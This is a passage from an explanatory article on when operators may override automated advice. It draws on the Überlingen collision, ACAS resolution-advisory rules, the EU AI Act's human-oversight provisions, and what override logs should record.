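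All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Either plan would probably have worked on its own. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if the avoidance system had not reacted, and the system's coordinated advisories would normally have moved the aircraft apart. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the avoidance system and the other followed the controller. Once both aircraft were descending, the Boeing crew reduced the gap in altitude by promptly obeying "descend faster".

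The software could reverse an advisory, but only under strict conditions meant to prevent too many reversals. One condition was that the aircraft had already passed each other's altitude by more than 100 feet in the new direction. These two were descending almost together, so the software issued no reversal.

A copilot on the Tupolev, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out twice that the system's advisory was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU notes that the crew didn't take into account that the other aircraft had very likely received the opposite advisory. This was the most important fact, and displaying it might have helped if there had been time to read it.

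The written rules were unclear too. The Tupolev's operations manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions. International procedures let pilots use their best judgement, a freedom the BFU considered incompatible with how the system works.

The usual case for overriding advice changes when crews have to coordinate. Unlike an operator managing a nitrogen tank, a crew that rejects coordinated advice has another crew relying on it to comply. Even a better plan can be dangerous if the other crew doesn't know about it. The same would apply if two neighbouring grid control rooms received coordinated recommendations and one departed from them without telling the other.

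### The permitted exceptions

The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* reproduces the European rule that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Pilots must respond immediately and follow the advisory, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. A separate clause forbids manoeuvring in the opposite direction and has no exception, so a crew that can't follow an advisory to climb still may not descend.

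Under US guidance, warnings of a stall, windshear (a sudden change in the wind) or approaching terrain take priority over a collision-avoidance advisory. The FAA also allows crews to disregard an advisory if they are certain that they can see the aircraft that caused it, that that aircraft isn't a collision hazard and that nothing else complicates the situation. However, it warns that crews may be looking at the wrong aircraft.

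The European rule doesn't mention this visual exception. EASA, the EU aviation regulator, has warned that some crews think their manuals let them disregard an advisory because of what they can see. It says the duty to respond applies in all weather conditions.

The controller also loses authority once a pilot reports an advisory, and must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller becomes responsible again for keeping the affected aircraft apart only after the crew has resumed its earlier clearance or accepted a new one.

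This transfer works only if the controller knows about the advisory. At Überlingen, the Boeing crew's report came 23 seconds after the advisory, and the controller missed it. The BFU recommended developing a way to send advisories to the ground automatically, but the FAA still warned in its 2024 guidance that controllers aren't automatically informed.

### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

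Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits and watch for faults. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page also requires that those people can:

- stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available for doing so
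- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

An argument graph could help with interpretation. However, these requirements don't specify that explanations must be faithful, so one like the satellite scheduler's map might be enough. They also don't specify how much time an operator must have. Stopping the system usually means stopping the software, which may leave the plant with the same problem and the operator without the software's help.

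Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system, but they also need their employer's permission to do so. Article 26 therefore requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

### Which control rooms it covers

The Act lists some high-risk uses in Annex III and reaches others through the product safety laws in Annex I. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. This gives different results for the control rooms discussed here:

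| Control room | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Power grid | High-risk if the aid is a safety component |
| Nuclear power station | Probably the same test, since it supplies electricity |
| Chemical plant | Not listed as a sector, but product safety law may make an aid high-risk, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment |
| Air traffic control | Not listed, but EU aviation rules must take the high-risk requirements into account |
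| Satellite operations | Not listed by name |
| Naval operations room | Outside the Act if the system is exclusively military |

Much depends on the term "safety component", which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined in July. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems meant solely for user assistance, optimisation or convenience don't have a safety purpose. A supplier might therefore call a grid aid "user assistance", but the aid could still qualify if bad advice could cause a dangerous blackout. It is less clear whether wrong advice counts as a failure when a person could have rejected it.

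An argument-based aid also has to qualify as an AI system. Under the Act's recitals, software that infers from encoded knowledge qualifies, but software that only carries out operations by rules that people wrote does not. The runway program is a borderline case because people wrote all eleven of its rules, but the software works out which arguments survive. It probably counts as AI, since it draws conclusions that nobody wrote down for each case.

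The same 2026 regulation postponed Article 14 from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I. As of December 2026, it doesn't yet bind any control room.

Some aids will be exempt for longer, because a supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Engineers may add rules to an argument-based aid every few months, and it is unclear from the regulation's recitals whether a new rule, or only a new reasoning method, would be a significant change.

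### Regulators on AI advice to operators

EASA's 2024 guidance classifies AI partly by how much authority people keep. Software that helps someone choose an action counts as assistance, and that person keeps full authority over the decision. Pilots, by contrast, normally have to follow collision advisories. The two rules are compatible because a controller who rejects a suggested heading can tell both pilots what to do instead, while a pilot who rejects an advisory can't rely on reaching the other crew in time.

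In September 2024, the US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint advice that bases the necessary precautions on how independently an AI system acts and how serious its failure would be. An aid that only recommends actions is among the less independent systems, but its advice could still have serious consequences if operators routinely accept it. The US regulator, the NRC, has long reserved a reactor's controls for licensed operators, so an aid's recommendation doesn't by itself authorise anyone to act. Neither the joint advice nor EASA's guidance is binding, and both predate the 2026 changes to the AI Act.

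### Responsibility without time to inspect

If a controller had ten seconds to decide, it would be unfair to blame them for a fault in the rules that engineers had missed. It would be reasonable to ask whether the controller followed their training and used what they already knew. A court might disagree, depending on national law, which the rules described here don't replace.

Aviation makes this easier by telling pilots in advance what to do. The FAA says it won't take enforcement action solely because of an advisory if the required equipment was working, the crew had completed any required training and they had otherwise complied with their clearance. Crews who don't respond to an advisory effectively take responsibility for staying clear of the other aircraft. When the system was new, US rules allowed pilots to depart from a clearance only in an emergency. The FAA therefore promised not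 to penalise pilots who departed from a clearance to follow an advisory, according to a 1995 FAA document.

The captain still has a general duty to avoid collisions. The UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* says that nothing in the rules relieves the pilot in command of the responsibility to take whatever action "will best avert collision". The BFU had criticised similar wording in the international rules because it didn't tell pilots clearly enough what to do, but a clearer rule now accompanies the general duty.

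Most control room aids have no comparable arrangement. If an employer declared that the operator always has the final decision, but installed an aid that left three seconds to make it, the operator would have formal authority but little real control. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist who objects that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

The Überlingen controller was in a similar position. He was working alone at two workstations because the other controller had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Nobody had told him that maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach him by phone.

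The BFU's purpose was to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. It named the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent as immediate causes, but also cited contradictory regulations and the way Skyguide, the air navigation company, managed its night staffing. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Skyguide received the most criticism and accepted failings in its training and safety management.

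An organisation that sets override conditions in advance because operators won't have time to read the justification should take responsibility for the results of following those conditions. If it wants operators to use their own judgement instead, it has to give them enough time and information to do so.

### What an override record should contain

The technical record already covers the advice, the arguments behind it and what was on the screen. An override record also has to show what the operator knew and was allowed to do:

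- what the operator did instead, and when
- the reason, with a note of whether the operator gave it at the time or afterwards
- the rule or exception that permitted the override, and who approved it
- who was informed, and whether they acknowledged the message
- staffing, and any equipment that was out of service
- what happened next.

Operators shouldn't have to type their actions, times and reasons during an emergency. The software can log the actions and times, and a voice recording can capture spoken reasons. Reasons given later are still useful, but knowing the outcome may have changed how the operator remembers the decision.

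Überlingen shows the value of such recordings. The cockpit recorder preserved the copilot's doubts, but the control room had no equivalent, and investigators relied heavily on interviews with the controller. The BFU recommended recording background conversation at controllers' workstations and making it possible to replay exactly what each display had shown.

A log that records only overrides of the aid would miss some of the most useful cases, in which an operator has serious doubts but follows the advice anyway. Operators should be able to flag such doubts with one button or a spoken word. Otherwise, if the advice turns out to be wrong, the record will look as though nobody had noticed a problem.
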